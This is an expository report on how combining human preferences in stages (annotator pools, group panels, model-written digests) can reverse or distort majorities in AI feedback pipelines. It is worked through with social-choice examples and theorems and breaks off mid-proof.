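# How Layered Aggregation Distorts Preferences in AI Feedback and Governance

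## How preferences pass through layers before they reach an AI system

Developers of AI systems collect people's opinions about how those systems should behave, and usually combine them before using them. Several people's judgments become one training label, a country's survey answers become a national position, and hundreds of written comments become a one-page summary. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has long included results about combining preferences in stages. These mostly concern elections, where a party can win most of the districts with fewer votes than its rival. The same arithmetic applies when people's ratings of a chatbot's answers are combined in stages.

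Suppose a developer pays nine people, called annotators, to judge a system's answers. They compare two answers to the same question, A and B. Annotators 1, 2, 4 and 5 prefer A, and the other five prefer B. They work in three pools of three. Each pool reports the answer that most of its members prefer, and the answer that more pools report wins.

| Pool | Prefer A | Prefer B | Votes for A minus votes for B | Pool reports |
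|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1–3 | 1, 2 | 3 | +1 | A |
| Annotators 4–6 | 4, 5 | 6 | +1 | A |
| Annotators 7–9 | none | 7, 8, 9 | −3 | B |

A wins by two pools to one, with four votes of nine.

Each pool here is a *block*, a set of people whose preferences are combined before being passed up. A *layer*, or tier, is one stage of combining, whose output is the input of the next stage; the example has two. *Direct aggregation* applies a rule once to everybody's preferences, without blocks, and here it picks B by five to four. The *margin* for an option is the number of votes for it minus the number against it, and the fourth column of the table gives A's margin in each block. These margins add up to −1, so A loses the direct count. Each pool reports the sign of its margin but not the size, so the last pool's three-vote margin against A counts no more than the one-vote lead for A in either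 of the other pools.

Both stages use *majority rule*, which picks the option with more votes and declares a tie when the votes are equal. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, this is the only rule that treats the options alike, lets added support break a tie, and gives the same result whenever two voters exchange their votes. Majority rule in pools fails the last condition. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2020) shows this with nine voters in three counties, arranged like the annotators' pools. If annotators 5 and 9 exchange votes, the total stays at five to four for B, but B now wins two of the three pools and therefore the overall result.

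### From a comparison to a trained system

Many of these judgments reach an AI system through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as a chain of aggregation steps. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer stores each pick as a label, then uses many labels to fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a numerical score. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

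The usual way of fitting the scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers answer y to answer y′ at

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a wider gap means a more lopsided one. When there are only two answers and the scores are free to take any value, the fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds in the labels. If the nine annotators' labels go in separately, B comes out ahead by ln(5/4), or about 0.22. If the three pool reports go in instead, A comes out ahead by ln 2, or about 0.69. So the pools reverse the order of the two scores and also triple the distance between them.

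Training then magnifies the gap. In Halpern and colleagues' idealized case, the trained system's odds of giving one answer over the other are the starting odds multiplied by e^(β × gap), where β sets how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 10. Training on the nine separate labels then produces a system that gives B about nine times as often as A, while training on the three pool reports produces one that gives A about a thousand times as often as B.

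Real prompts have many possible answers, and majority rule can fail to produce a winner when there are three or more. For example, one annotator might rank three answers A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, in which every option loses to some other option by a majority.

The *Borda count* avoids cycles by giving each option one point for every option a voter ranks below it, then adding up the points across voters. It can disagree with majority rule even where there is no cycle. If three annotators rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then A beats each rival by three to two, but B has seven Borda points to A's six because nobody ranks B last. A developer who fits a reward model is already using something close to the Borda count. If comparisons are unlimited and each answer's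 score can take any value, the fitted scores rank answers exactly as their Borda scores do. Halpern and colleagues trace this result back through several independent discoveries.

### Three kinds of layer

Some pipelines combine many people's preferences without layers. A common way to collect RLHF data is to take one annotation per comparison and train the reward model on every label, which pools all the annotators directly. *ResponseRank* (2025) imitates this practice using a dataset with four annotations per comparison, drawing one of the four at random for training. For evaluation, it uses the dataset's official labels, which do have a layer because each is a majority vote of the four annotations.

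**Annotator pools.** *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a layered pipeline at NVIDIA. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on its 40,476 comparisons. Three to five of them scored each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team discarded any comparison for which an annotator found neither answer valid. For each remaining comparison, it kept the three scores that agreed most, dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded to a whole number. The reward model learns from that single number, and comparisons that round to zero are left out of training.

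These rules are stricter than a majority vote. Three annotators who split two to one can pass the filter only if all of them chose "slightly better", because −1 and +1 are two points apart. Their average is then a third of a point, which rounds to zero, so every label in the reward model's training comes from three annotators who picked the same answer. Three out of at most five is a majority, so the filter cannot produce a label that contradicts most of the people who scored that comparison. It does, however, remove the record of how divided they were. Applied to the nine annotators, it would discard the two split pools and keep the unanimous one, and B would win.

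**Regional and group panels.** *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a representative sample of 1,002 US adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed statements and voted on one another's through Polis, an online deliberation platform. A clustering algorithm then sorted the voters by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These total 1,094, more than the stated number of participants.) For each statement, the team estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares. The statements with the highest products, up to a total of 95 distinct ideas, became the written principles for training a model.

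This pipeline is layered too, because each group counts once in the product, whatever its size. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one accept a statement. Direct support is then about 79%, and the product is 0.475. A statement that 72% of each group accepts has less direct support but ranks higher, because its product is 0.518. The team chose the product to protect smaller groups from being outvoted. The process excluded two opposed statements, one putting the common good ahead of individual rights and the other putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because neither had enough agreement across the groups.

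The blocks can also be countries. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) tests federated training in which each country keeps its data and sends only reward scores to a central server, which combines them.

**Model-written digests.** A *digest* is a summary of many people's opinions, written by a language model, that later stages read in place of the originals. OpenAI's CoVal project built one from a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four chatbot answers to each prompt, rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10, and could add their own criteria (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). The full version of the dataset keeps all usable criteria, about 15 per prompt, including contradictory ones. For the core version, a language model and human reviewers merged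 duplicates and selected up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. Scoring answers with the core version therefore puts a layer between participants' views and the scores. The full version stays much closer to those views, although models had already cleaned it. OpenAI presents both versions mainly as diagnostic tools, and the project did not train a system on them.

An earlier use of the same survey came closer to affecting deployed systems. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), either a reasoning model or a researcher turned participants' rankings and comments into proposed changes to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others. This process was layered, but the automated version had an unusual feedback loop, which tested each draft against the participants' original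 rankings and kept the drafts that improved agreement. The company did not take the final wording back to the participants.

A digest can also amount to a plain majority vote. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) prompts a model to label each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, count the labels, and write a consensus view that follows whichever side has more than half. A model that follows this prompt writes a consensus for B when it receives all nine annotators' opinions in one batch, but for A when it receives them in three batches of three and then receives the three consensus views as a fourth batch.

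However, using a model to analyze responses doesn't always add a layer. For *What 81,000 people*, Anthropic had its model Claude assign each interviewee's main hope for AI to a category, then published the share in each, such as 18.8% for professional excellence. Claude may misread an interview, but each interviewee still counts once in a single overall tally.

### Separating layering from other faults

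Someone who dislikes the outcome of one of these pipelines may have any of three complaints, and they are easy to confuse.

The people a developer consults may be a biased sample, and changing how their answers are counted does not remove that bias. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI. OpenAI required participants to read English and drew about a third of them from the United States.

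The voting rule itself may be poor. Majority rule ignores how strongly people feel, so if the four annotators who prefer A care strongly and the other five barely care, B's direct win is open to criticism. Critics of the Borda count object that it favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. These objections apply even when everybody's preferences go into a single count.

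A third complaint, and the subject of this report, is that the layering itself may have changed the result. In the running example, the sample includes all nine annotators and majority rule applies throughout, and A wins only because the votes are counted in pools. The other two complaints are discussed only where they could be mistaken for this one. For instance, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that model-written summaries tend to under-represent minority stances. A single summary of everybody's comments can have that flaw, so the finding does not by itself show that summarizing summaries does harm.

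One test isolates the effect of layering by holding individual preferences fixed, changing only the layers, and checking whether the result changes. The simplest version compares the layered result with direct aggregation. Another version regroups the annotators. If annotators 5 and 9 swap places, the pools choose B. There are 280 ways to divide nine people into three pools of three, and with these same preferences A wins in 60 of them and B in 220.

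The test isolates the effect of the digest only if the rule also stays the same, which is rare in published comparisons. CoVal comes close. Its two versions start from the same people's ratings and order pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time. But the full version weights each criterion by its average rating and by how many people rated it, while the core version weights its few criteria equally. The roughly 10% disagreement therefore mixes the effects of the digest and the different scoring formula, and Hitzig and colleagues list bias in the model's synthesis and bias in the scoring as separate limitations. The 90% figure measures agreement between the versions, not how well either reflects the participants' views. The two versions matched the crowd's own ranking of new answers about equally well, on 75% and 76% of pairs.

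The other obstacle is a lack of individual-level data. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few datasets keep each annotator's label when several people judge the same pair of answers. HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, provides only aggregated scores. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. Country surveys have a similar gap, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping respondent-level records wherever licenses and privacy allow, even when the headline result is national. For a single yes-or-no question, a researcher can recover the direct result by adding up the votes from each block's headcount and percentages. But the researcher needs individual answers to redraw the blocks or follow the same people across several questions.

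## How a majority of majorities can reverse a majority

In the nine-annotator example, four people outvote five because of how they are distributed among the pools. A layered result that goes against the direct majority is an *inversion*, which writers on elections also call the referendum paradox. With larger blocks or more layers, a minority much smaller than four in nine can win, but only if its members are in the right blocks.

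### The smallest group that can win

A *winning coalition* is a set of voters who decide the result whenever they all agree, however everyone else votes. The way to find the smallest one is to start at the top layer and work down. Suppose every block at every layer has m members, and m is odd. At the top, A needs (m+1)/2 of the m reports. Each of those reports needs (m+1)/2 of the reports below it, and so on down to the individual voters. With L layers, the smallest winning coalition therefore has

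((m+1)/2)^L members out of m^L voters.

Everyone outside the coalition can vote for B without changing the result.

| Members per block | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 8 of 27 (30%) | 16 of 81 (20%) |
| 5 | 9 of 25 (36%) | 27 of 125 (22%) | 81 of 625 (13%) |
| 11 | 36 of 121 (30%) | 216 of 1,331 (16%) | 1,296 of 14,641 (9%) |
| Very large | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |

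In very large blocks, (m+1)/2 is barely more than half of m, so the share approaches (1/2)^L. With two layers, the limit is 25%. At this extreme, the winning side takes just over half the votes in just over half the blocks and none elsewhere, so the losing side has almost 75% of the votes. Miller (2011), in *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College*, calls this the "25%–75% rule" and finds it in a passing remark by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider in 1942. Kenneth May treated it more formally in 1948, four years before publishing his theorem on majority rule.

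The rule also requires blocks of equal size. Bartholdi and colleagues give an example with 1,000 voters in three counties, where voters 1 and 2 each have a county to themselves and the other 998 share the third. If each county has one vote, voters 1 and 2 can decide every outcome by voting the same way.

For a fixed number of people, many layers of small blocks allow a smaller minority to win than a few layers of large blocks. Among 729 voters, a direct majority needs 365. Two layers of blocks of 27 lower the minimum to 196, three layers of blocks of nine lower it to 125, and six layers of blocks of three lower it to 64, which is under 9% of the voters.

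Bartholdi and colleagues prove that blocks of three are the worst case. If the hierarchy has the same shape for every voter, a winning coalition among n people must have at least n^(log₃ 2) members, or about n^0.63, and a hierarchy of threes reaches that minimum. When a group is divided into d parts, the coalition needs to win only (d+1)/2 of them. The ratio of (d+1)/2 to d^(log₃ 2) is 1 when d is 3 and rises as d increases, so larger splits require a larger coalition for the same number of people. Ten layers of three cover 59,049 people, of whom 1,024, or 1.7%, can win. That percentage falls toward zero as layers are added.

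### Equal roles do not prevent it

Equal blocks favor nobody in advance, even though such small coalitions can win. Unequal counties do favor the people in the small ones. Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule *equitable* if, for any two voters, some rearrangement of the whole electorate puts the first in the second's place and never changes a result. The annotators' pools meet this definition because annotators 1 and 2 can trade places within their pool, and annotators 1 and 4 can trade places if their whole pools do. So if everyone votes at random, every annotator has the same chance of casting the deciding vote.

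Under an equitable rule, a winning coalition can be small, but it must include at least √n of the n voters. This is easy to show when the voters sit in a circle and rotating them never changes the result. If a winning coalition is shifted k places around the circle, the shifted set is also a winning coalition. The two sets must share a member, because otherwise they could vote opposite ways and both would have to win. Two members of the original coalition must therefore sit k places apart. This holds for each of the n possible shifts. A coalition of s people contains s² ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves, so s² must be at least n. Bartholdi and colleagues use group theory to extend the argument to every equitable rule.

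Some other rules that give everybody an equal role let smaller coalitions win than layered majorities do, and come close to the floor. In one of them, each voter sits on a row committee and a column committee of a square grid. If all the members of some row and some column agree, their choice wins. Otherwise, the majority of all voters decides. A coalition of 2√n − 1 people can therefore win. For 59,049 voters that is 485 people, compared with 1,024 for the hierarchy of threes and a floor of 243.

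Layering gives equal roles to individuals but not to pairs. Annotators 1 and 2 share a pool while annotators 1 and 4 do not, and no rearrangement of annotators that preserves every result can turn the first pair into the second. Bartholdi and colleagues show that, for almost every population size, simple majority is the only rule that treats the two options alike, lets added support break ties, and gives every pair of voters the same joint role. If every group of six must have the same joint role, this holds for every population size.

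### How often chance produces an inversion

A small coalition wins only if its members are in the right groups. Of the 126 possible sets of four among the nine annotators, 27 (21%) can win. With 27 people grouped by threes in three layers, only 2,187 of the 2,220,075 possible sets of eight can win, or about one in a thousand. The minimum coalition size is therefore a poor guide to how often inversions happen. Estimating their frequency requires an assumption about how people vote, and researchers have mostly used two.

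Under *impartial culture*, each voter independently chooses A or B with equal probability, so all 512 patterns of votes from the nine annotators are equally likely. A wins with only four votes in 27 of these patterns, and B does in another 27, so the probability of an inversion is 54/512, or 10.5%.

The second model is *impartial anonymous culture*. In the version used for blocks, A's share of the vote in each block is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, independently of the other blocks. Half of all blocks split more unevenly than 75 to 25. If each voter flips a coin instead, A's share in a block of 10,000 voters is almost always within 1.5 percentage points of 50%.

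The second model has a simple solution for three large blocks of equal size. Suppose A wins the first two blocks and B wins the third. Let a and b be the amounts by which A's shares exceed one half in the first two, and let c be the amount by which A falls short in the third. B has more votes overall when a + b is less than c. For a given c, the points (a, b) that satisfy this form a triangle of area c²/2. Adding up these areas as c runs from 0 to 1/2 gives a volume of

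(1/2)³ / 6 = 1/48.

All possible combinations of the three shares fill a cube of volume 1, so the probability of this case equals its volume, 1/48. Any of the three blocks can be the odd one out, and either side can be the overall loser, which makes six such cases. Their total probability is 6/48, or 1/8.

Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, derive this figure and calculate how quickly the probability approaches it as the blocks grow. The probability is 9.4% with three voters in each block and 12.4% with 21. They also use geometry on a sphere to solve the coin-flip model for three large blocks, and get 16.2%.

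| Number of large, equal blocks | Fair coin flips | Uniform block shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| Many (odd number) | 20.6% | 16.7% |

Feix and colleagues estimated the bottom row by simulation, at about 20.5% and 16.5%. Earlier work had already found the exact limits. In *The Theoretical Shapley-Shubik Probability of an Election Inversion*, de Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues (2018) credit the first limit to a 1975 paper by Hinich, Mickelsen and Ordeshook, and the second, which is exactly 1/6, to May in 1948.

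The figures for four blocks are low because Feix and colleagues do not count ties as inversions, and four blocks split two to two 37.5% of the time in either model. Lahrach and Merlin (2010), in *Assessing the probability of the referendum paradox*, point out that a stricter definition would count every tie as an inversion, on the grounds that the popular winner should have won outright. If a coin toss settles the ties instead, the side with fewer votes wins half of them. The chance of an inversion then rises to 22.9% with coin-flipping voters and 20.8% with uniform shares, so an even number of blocks gives no protection.

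The blocks report only the signs of their margins, and the two models differ in how much the sizes vary. If every block had a margin of the same size, adding up the signs would give the same winner as adding up the votes, and there would be no inversions. The more the sizes vary, the less the signs reveal about the total. With many equal blocks and evenly matched sides, the probability of an inversion is

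arccos(r) / π,

where r is the average size of a margin divided by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared margin). Coin flips produce many small margins and a few much larger ones, so r is about 0.80 and the probability is 20.6%. Uniform shares produce less uneven margins, so r is about 0.87 and the probability is 1/6.

The probability here depends on the shape of the distribution of margins, not on how strongly voters in the same district are correlated. Feix and colleagues show that confining the uniform shares to a narrow band around 50% leaves the probability unchanged, even though it makes voters in a district far less alike. Lahrach and Merlin's explanation, which attributes the lower figure to this correlation, is therefore incomplete.

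The published figures for uniform shares were once in dispute. Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis*, a paper that first appeared in 2007, agreed with Feix and colleagues on three and four blocks but gave 61/384 for five, where Feix and colleagues had 55/384. Their values kept rising for seven and nine blocks, and they doubted that the limit was near 16.5%. Lepelley, Merlin and Rouet (2011), in *Three ways to compute accurately the probability of the referendum paradox*, replied by describing the disagreement and giving further methods of calculation. Feix and colleagues' figure is correct. The inequalities in Wilson and Pritchard's paper set no upper limit on A's votes in the blocks A wins, so they include impossible cases where A has more than 100% of a block. The other conditions happen to rule these cases out with three or four blocks, but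 not with five, where they add exactly 6/384.

Both models also leave out anything that sways voters everywhere at once. In the original form of impartial anonymous culture, a single random level of support applies to the whole electorate, and voters then decide independently. De Mouzon and colleagues calculate that with three blocks of n voters, the probability of an inversion under this model is about 0.13/√n, or roughly one in 800 for blocks of 10,000. Inversions are this rare because all the blocks lean the same way unless the level of support is very close to 50%.

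Real electorates probably fall somewhere between one shared opinion and fully separate ones. *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (Kirsch and Toth, 2021) describes a model that combines the two. Each group's leaning is the sum of a local influence and a global one, and the paper's first example draws both from the same uniform distribution. Applying Feix and colleagues' three-block formula to that example gives an inversion probability of exactly 1/12, so the shared influence removes a third of the inversions that occur when the blocks are independent.

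### When layers magnify the majority

Layering can also increase the majority's lead. Suppose a share p of a large population prefers A, and a developer assigns people to blocks of three at random. A block reports A if all three members prefer it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Together these come to

3p² − 2p³.

If the next layer groups the reports at random in threes, the same formula applies again, with the new share in place of p. Support of 55% becomes 57.5% after one layer, 61% after two, 66% after three and 98% after seven. Near an even split, each layer multiplies the lead by about 1.5. Support of exactly 50% does not change.

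The gain comes from consulting more people, not from layering, and a direct count of the same people would gain more. With two layers of three, which take in nine people, A wins 61.1% of the time, compared with 62.1% in a direct vote among nine. With seven layers, which take in 2,187 people, B still wins 1.7% of the time, whereas in a direct vote among that many people B would win about once in a million.

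### Ties that favor one side

The French physicist Serge Galam has studied this kind of hierarchy since the 1980s, and Feix and colleagues cite his work as a more complex setting for the same paradox. In his model, small groups drawn at random from the population each elect a representative by majority. Those representatives form random groups that elect the next level, and so on to the top. With odd-sized groups, adding levels makes the side with more than half the population nearly certain to win. Even-sized groups can tie, and Galam considers what happens if a tied group keeps the party already in power.

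Take groups of four. A challenger now needs at least three of the four votes, so its support after each level is

p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) = 4p³ − 3p⁴.

If a coin toss settles ties instead, the formula simplifies to 3p² − 2p³, the same as for groups of three. The tie rule therefore accounts for the whole difference between the two columns below, both of which start with 60% of the population supporting the challenger.

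| Level | Coin toss settles ties | Ties go to the party in power |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 60% | 60% |
| First | 64.8% | 47.5% |
| Second | 71.6% | 27.6% |
| Third | 80.3% | 6.7% |
| Fourth | 89.9% | 0.1% |

At 60% support, about 35% of the first-level groups tie. The challenger loses all of these ties and, as a result, its majority. It starts the second level behind, and each further level widens the gap.

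The threshold is the level of support that the formula leaves unchanged, which is (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%. A challenger with less support than that loses if there are enough levels, so the party in power can stay there with little more than 23% of the population. Larger groups tie less often, so the threshold drops to about 65% for groups of six. For groups of two it is 100%, because the challenger needs both votes to win a group.

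The groups are random at every level, so the effect doesn't depend on clustering of opinion. A rule that seems cautious and harmless, such as keeping the existing policy whenever a panel splits evenly, can have this effect if several successive layers apply it.

### Closeness, depth and clustering

Of these mechanisms, only a one-sided tie rule reliably defeats a large majority in randomly formed blocks. Without such a rule, the risk of reversal depends on how close the vote is, how many layers it passes through, and how opinion clusters within blocks.

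A lead prevents inversions much more reliably when there are many blocks. If voters decide independently and one side has any fixed lead, every sufficiently large block sides with the majority and inversions disappear. Feix and colleagues also studied blocks that differ from one another, with A's share in each block equally likely to fall anywhere in a band around A's average support. The figures below use a band that extends ten percentage points either side of the average. The figures for three blocks come from their exact formula, and those for 51 blocks come from their simulations.

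| A's average support | Three blocks | 51 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | about 16.5% |
| 52% | 13.2% | about 7% |
| 53% | 13.2% | about 1.5% |
| 55% | 10.2% | almost zero |

With 51 blocks, the random differences between them largely cancel out, and a lead of a few points is enough to win most of them. But when there are only three, one lopsided block can outweigh the other two in the total vote, so a small lead for A barely changes the risk of a reversal. A comfortable overall lead is therefore weaker evidence that the layered result is right when a system divides people into only a few groups.

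Extra layers raise the risk of an inversion even when the number of people stays the same, because each layer discards the sizes of another set of margins. Suppose 27 people each vote by flipping a fair coin. An inversion occurs in 14.3% of all possible vote patterns with three blocks of nine, and in 14.8% with nine blocks of three. Adding a third layer by grouping those nine blocks into three groups of three raises the figure to 19.5%.

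Clustering is most likely to reverse a majority when one side wins its blocks narrowly and the other wins by wide margins. Suppose there are many equal-sized blocks, each equally likely to favor either side. If nine in ten split 52.5 to 47.5 and the rest are unanimous, the formula for many blocks gives an inversion 35% of the time. The unanimous blocks largely determine the popular vote, but they are only a tenth of the blocks.

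Lahrach and Merlin repeat an example by the political scientist Hannu Nurmi in which both sides win their districts by wide margins. A country has 200 districts with 310,000 voters each. In 150 of them, 200,000 people vote No on a proposal and 110,000 vote Yes. In the other 50, everybody votes Yes. The proposal has 32 million votes to 30 million, but if each district's representative follows the local majority, it fails by 150 to 50. If the Yes voters were spread evenly across the country, the proposal would have 51.6% in every district and pass unanimously. A developer can spread opinion out in this way by shuffling annotators between pools, but not when the blocks are countries.

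## What theorems prove about passing preferences upward

When the blocks can't be rearranged, a designer might look for a better rule than majority, one that gives the same result however members are divided into blocks. Social choice theorists have searched for such rules since the 1960s, but if each block passes up the same kind of preference its members hold, they have found few that anyone would want to use. The difficulty disappears if blocks instead pass up totals that a later stage can add, but those totals must mean the same thing in every block.

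### Councils that vote by majority

The first results described layered systems without ruling any out. Murakami (1966), in *Formal Structure of Majority Decision*, set out to extend May's theorem from direct votes to representative systems, in which councils vote by majority and their decisions count as votes in higher councils. Fine (1972), in *Some Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Representative Decision on Two Alternatives*, defined such systems as repeated simple majority votes on the results of earlier votes.

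Murakami conjectured that such systems include every rule for two options that meets three conditions: the result switches if every voter switches sides, no single voter dictates it, and the rule meets a strong form of the requirement that added support never hurts an option. Fishburn (1971) proved the conjecture in *The Theory of Representative Majority Decision*. Fishburn (1975) showed in *Three-valued representative systems* that n voters never need more than n − 1 layers, even when they can abstain.

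If nobody abstains, councils with three seats are enough. *Notes on CSPs and Polymorphisms* (2022) proves that n voters then need at most n − 2 layers of them. A direct majority vote among five people can itself take this form. Let M(a, b, c) be the majority of three seats, and let

G(a; b, c, d) = M(a, b, M(a, c, d)),

which in effect gives a two votes and the others one each. Then

M( G(1; 3, 4, 5), G(2; 1, 4, 5), G(3; 2, 4, 5) )

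always matches the majority of the five. For example, if voters 1, 4 and 5 prefer A, the first two councils report A and the third reports B, so A wins.

So layers of majority votes don't have to distort preferences. This arrangement avoids distortion because people sit on several councils, with five people filling 15 seats, whereas an annotator normally belongs to one pool and a citizen to one country. The design is hardly practical for larger electorates, because the number of seats in the construction from *Notes on CSPs and Polymorphisms* grows roughly as n^4.3, where n is the number of voters.

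Both the direct vote and the hierarchies that can contradict it satisfy Murakami's conditions. Distinguishing them requires a condition that compares one grouping of voters with another.

### Representative consistency

Chambers (2007), in *Consistent representative democracy*, supplies that condition and calls it *representative consistency*. The version below follows Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, with simpler symbols. A rule f is representatively consistent if

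f(P(J)) = f( f(P(K₁))^K₁, …, f(P(Kₘ))^Kₘ )

for every finite group J, every list of preferences its members could have, and every way of dividing them into blocks.

P(J) is the list of preferences of the members of J. The blocks K₁ to Kₘ together contain each member of J exactly once. The rule f turns a preference list of any length into one collective preference, so f(P(K₁)) is the first block's report. The superscript K₁ means that the second stage receives one copy of that report for each member of the block. The left side of the equation is direct aggregation, and the right side is the layered result.

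The copies give each block weight in proportion to its population. A block of 998 people counts 998 times and a block of one counts once, so a failure of the condition cannot come from small counties having excess power. The nine annotators are in pools of equal size, so weighting does not change their result. The second stage receives six copies of A and three of B and picks A, while the direct count picks B. Majority rule therefore fails the condition even with correct weights.

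### One vote against eight

Chambers combines representative consistency with two modest requirements. *Unanimity* means an option wins if everybody votes for it, and *anonymity* means the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote. When people vote for one option from a finite list, the only rules that meet all three conditions are what Chambers calls *partial priority rules*, in which a single voter can veto certain options.

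The case of two options shows why. Suppose the rule must always name a winner and picks A when two voters disagree. One voter supports A and eight support B. If the A voter shares a block with one B voter and each other voter has a separate block, the pair elects A and passes up two votes for it. The second stage then has two votes for A and seven for B, and representative consistency requires it to produce the same winner as the original vote. Pairing an A vote with a B vote again gives three against six, and after eight such steps all nine votes are for A. Unanimity then makes A the winner, so one vote for A must beat eight for B.

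With more options, the rule needs an order in which any two options have a highest option at or below both. The winner is the highest option at or below everything that received a vote. For instance, if reviewers can vote to approve, reject or escalate, the rule might approve or reject only when the vote is unanimous, and otherwise escalate. The number of votes on each side has no effect. This can be right for a safety flag, where a developer may want one annotator's "unsafe" to decide the result however many layers follow, but it is a poor way to learn which answer most people prefer.

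Bervoets and Merlin (2010), in *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They fix the number of voters and districts, let districts use different rules, and give the second stage only the district winners, not the district populations. They require only that the layered result stay the same when voters move between districts, not that it match a direct vote.

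They also require every district to elect a candidate whom all its voters support. The remaining systems either elect the same candidate whatever the votes, or let every voter change the result of some unanimous election by switching sides alone. To prove that everybody has this power if one voter does, suppose one voter can overturn a unanimous vote for a by switching to b. If that voter is alone in the first district, that district reports b while the others report a. If a different voter is alone there and makes the same switch, the second stage receives the same reports and gives the same result. Since moving voters between districts can't change the result, either voter has this power in any district.

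For two candidates, Bervoets and Merlin list all the possibilities. Apart from systems with a fixed winner, four rules depend on whether the vote is unanimous. Some of these are perverse, such as one that elects a only if everybody votes for b. If the unanimity requirement applies only to districts with one voter, there is another family of rules, where the winner depends on whether a number of votes is odd or even. Under these rules, any one voter who switches reverses the result.

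These proofs rely on very small districts, which a developer could rule out. Bervoets and Merlin report that their two-candidate theorem holds when every district has two voters, but they only conjecture that it holds for equal districts of three or more. Earlier work by Laffond and Lainé, which they summarize, gives some reason to doubt that equal sizes help, because it shows that direct and two-stage majority voting over three or more options can conflict even when all districts are the same size.

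### Rankings and strengths of preference

Mori proves that it isn't enough either for blocks to pass full rankings upward, although a ranking contains more information than a vote for one option. Mori's conditions are representative consistency, anonymity, weak Pareto and neutrality. *Weak Pareto* requires the group to rank one option above another whenever every member does. *Neutrality* requires the rule to treat the options alike, so that relabeling them in everybody's preferences relabels them the same way in the result.

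With ordinal rankings, which may include ties, no rule meets all four conditions when there are four or more options. This theorem assumes an unlimited supply of possible voters. With *expected-utility preferences*, no rule meets the conditions when there are three or more options. These preferences also cover lotteries, such as whether someone would take B for certain over a coin toss between A and C. This shows how far apart a person's options are relative to one another, but not how much that person cares compared with other people.

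Both limits are exact. With two options, one rule meets the conditions. It reports the voters' preference if they all share it and declares a tie otherwise, even if the only difference is that some voters are indifferent. With three options and ordinal rankings, two rules meet the conditions. One places every option that anyone ranks first in a tie for the top, removes those options, and repeats the process with the rest. The other does the same from the bottom up, starting with the options that anyone ranks last.

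The first of these rules fails with four options. Suppose three voters have the rankings A > B > D > C, A > C > B > D and B > A > C > D. Applied directly, the rule ties A with B at the top and C with D below them, because the first voter prefers D to C and the other two prefer C to D. If the first two voters form a block, it reports A first, B and C tied, and D last. The second stage then places C above D because the block's report omits the first voter's preference for D over C.

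Mori's proof for expected-utility preferences starts from a Condorcet cycle. The numbers below show the spacing of each voter's preferences.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The proof also uses a known theorem about expected utility. Under weak Pareto, a group's utilities are, apart from a change of scale, a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with no negative weights and at least one positive.

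The three voters are symmetric, so anonymity and neutrality require a tie among A, B and C. If voters 2 and 3 form a block, the second stage receives voter 1's preference and two copies of the block's, and it must again produce a tie. The block cannot be indifferent, because both its members prefer C to A. Its utilities can cancel voter 1's only if they are the reverse, −1, 0 and 1 for A, B and C. So the rule must produce a tie when one voter ranks A > B > C and two voters have the opposite preference.

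A different grouping of those three people puts the A > B > C voter in a pair with one of the opponents. By symmetry, the pair must rank A and C equally. The second stage combines two copies of the pair's preference with the remaining opponent's, and the result must still be a tie. Because the remaining opponent prefers C to A, their weight must be zero and the pair must be indifferent among all three options. Two indifferent people and one person who ranks C > B > A therefore produce a tie, although nobody objects to that person's ranking.

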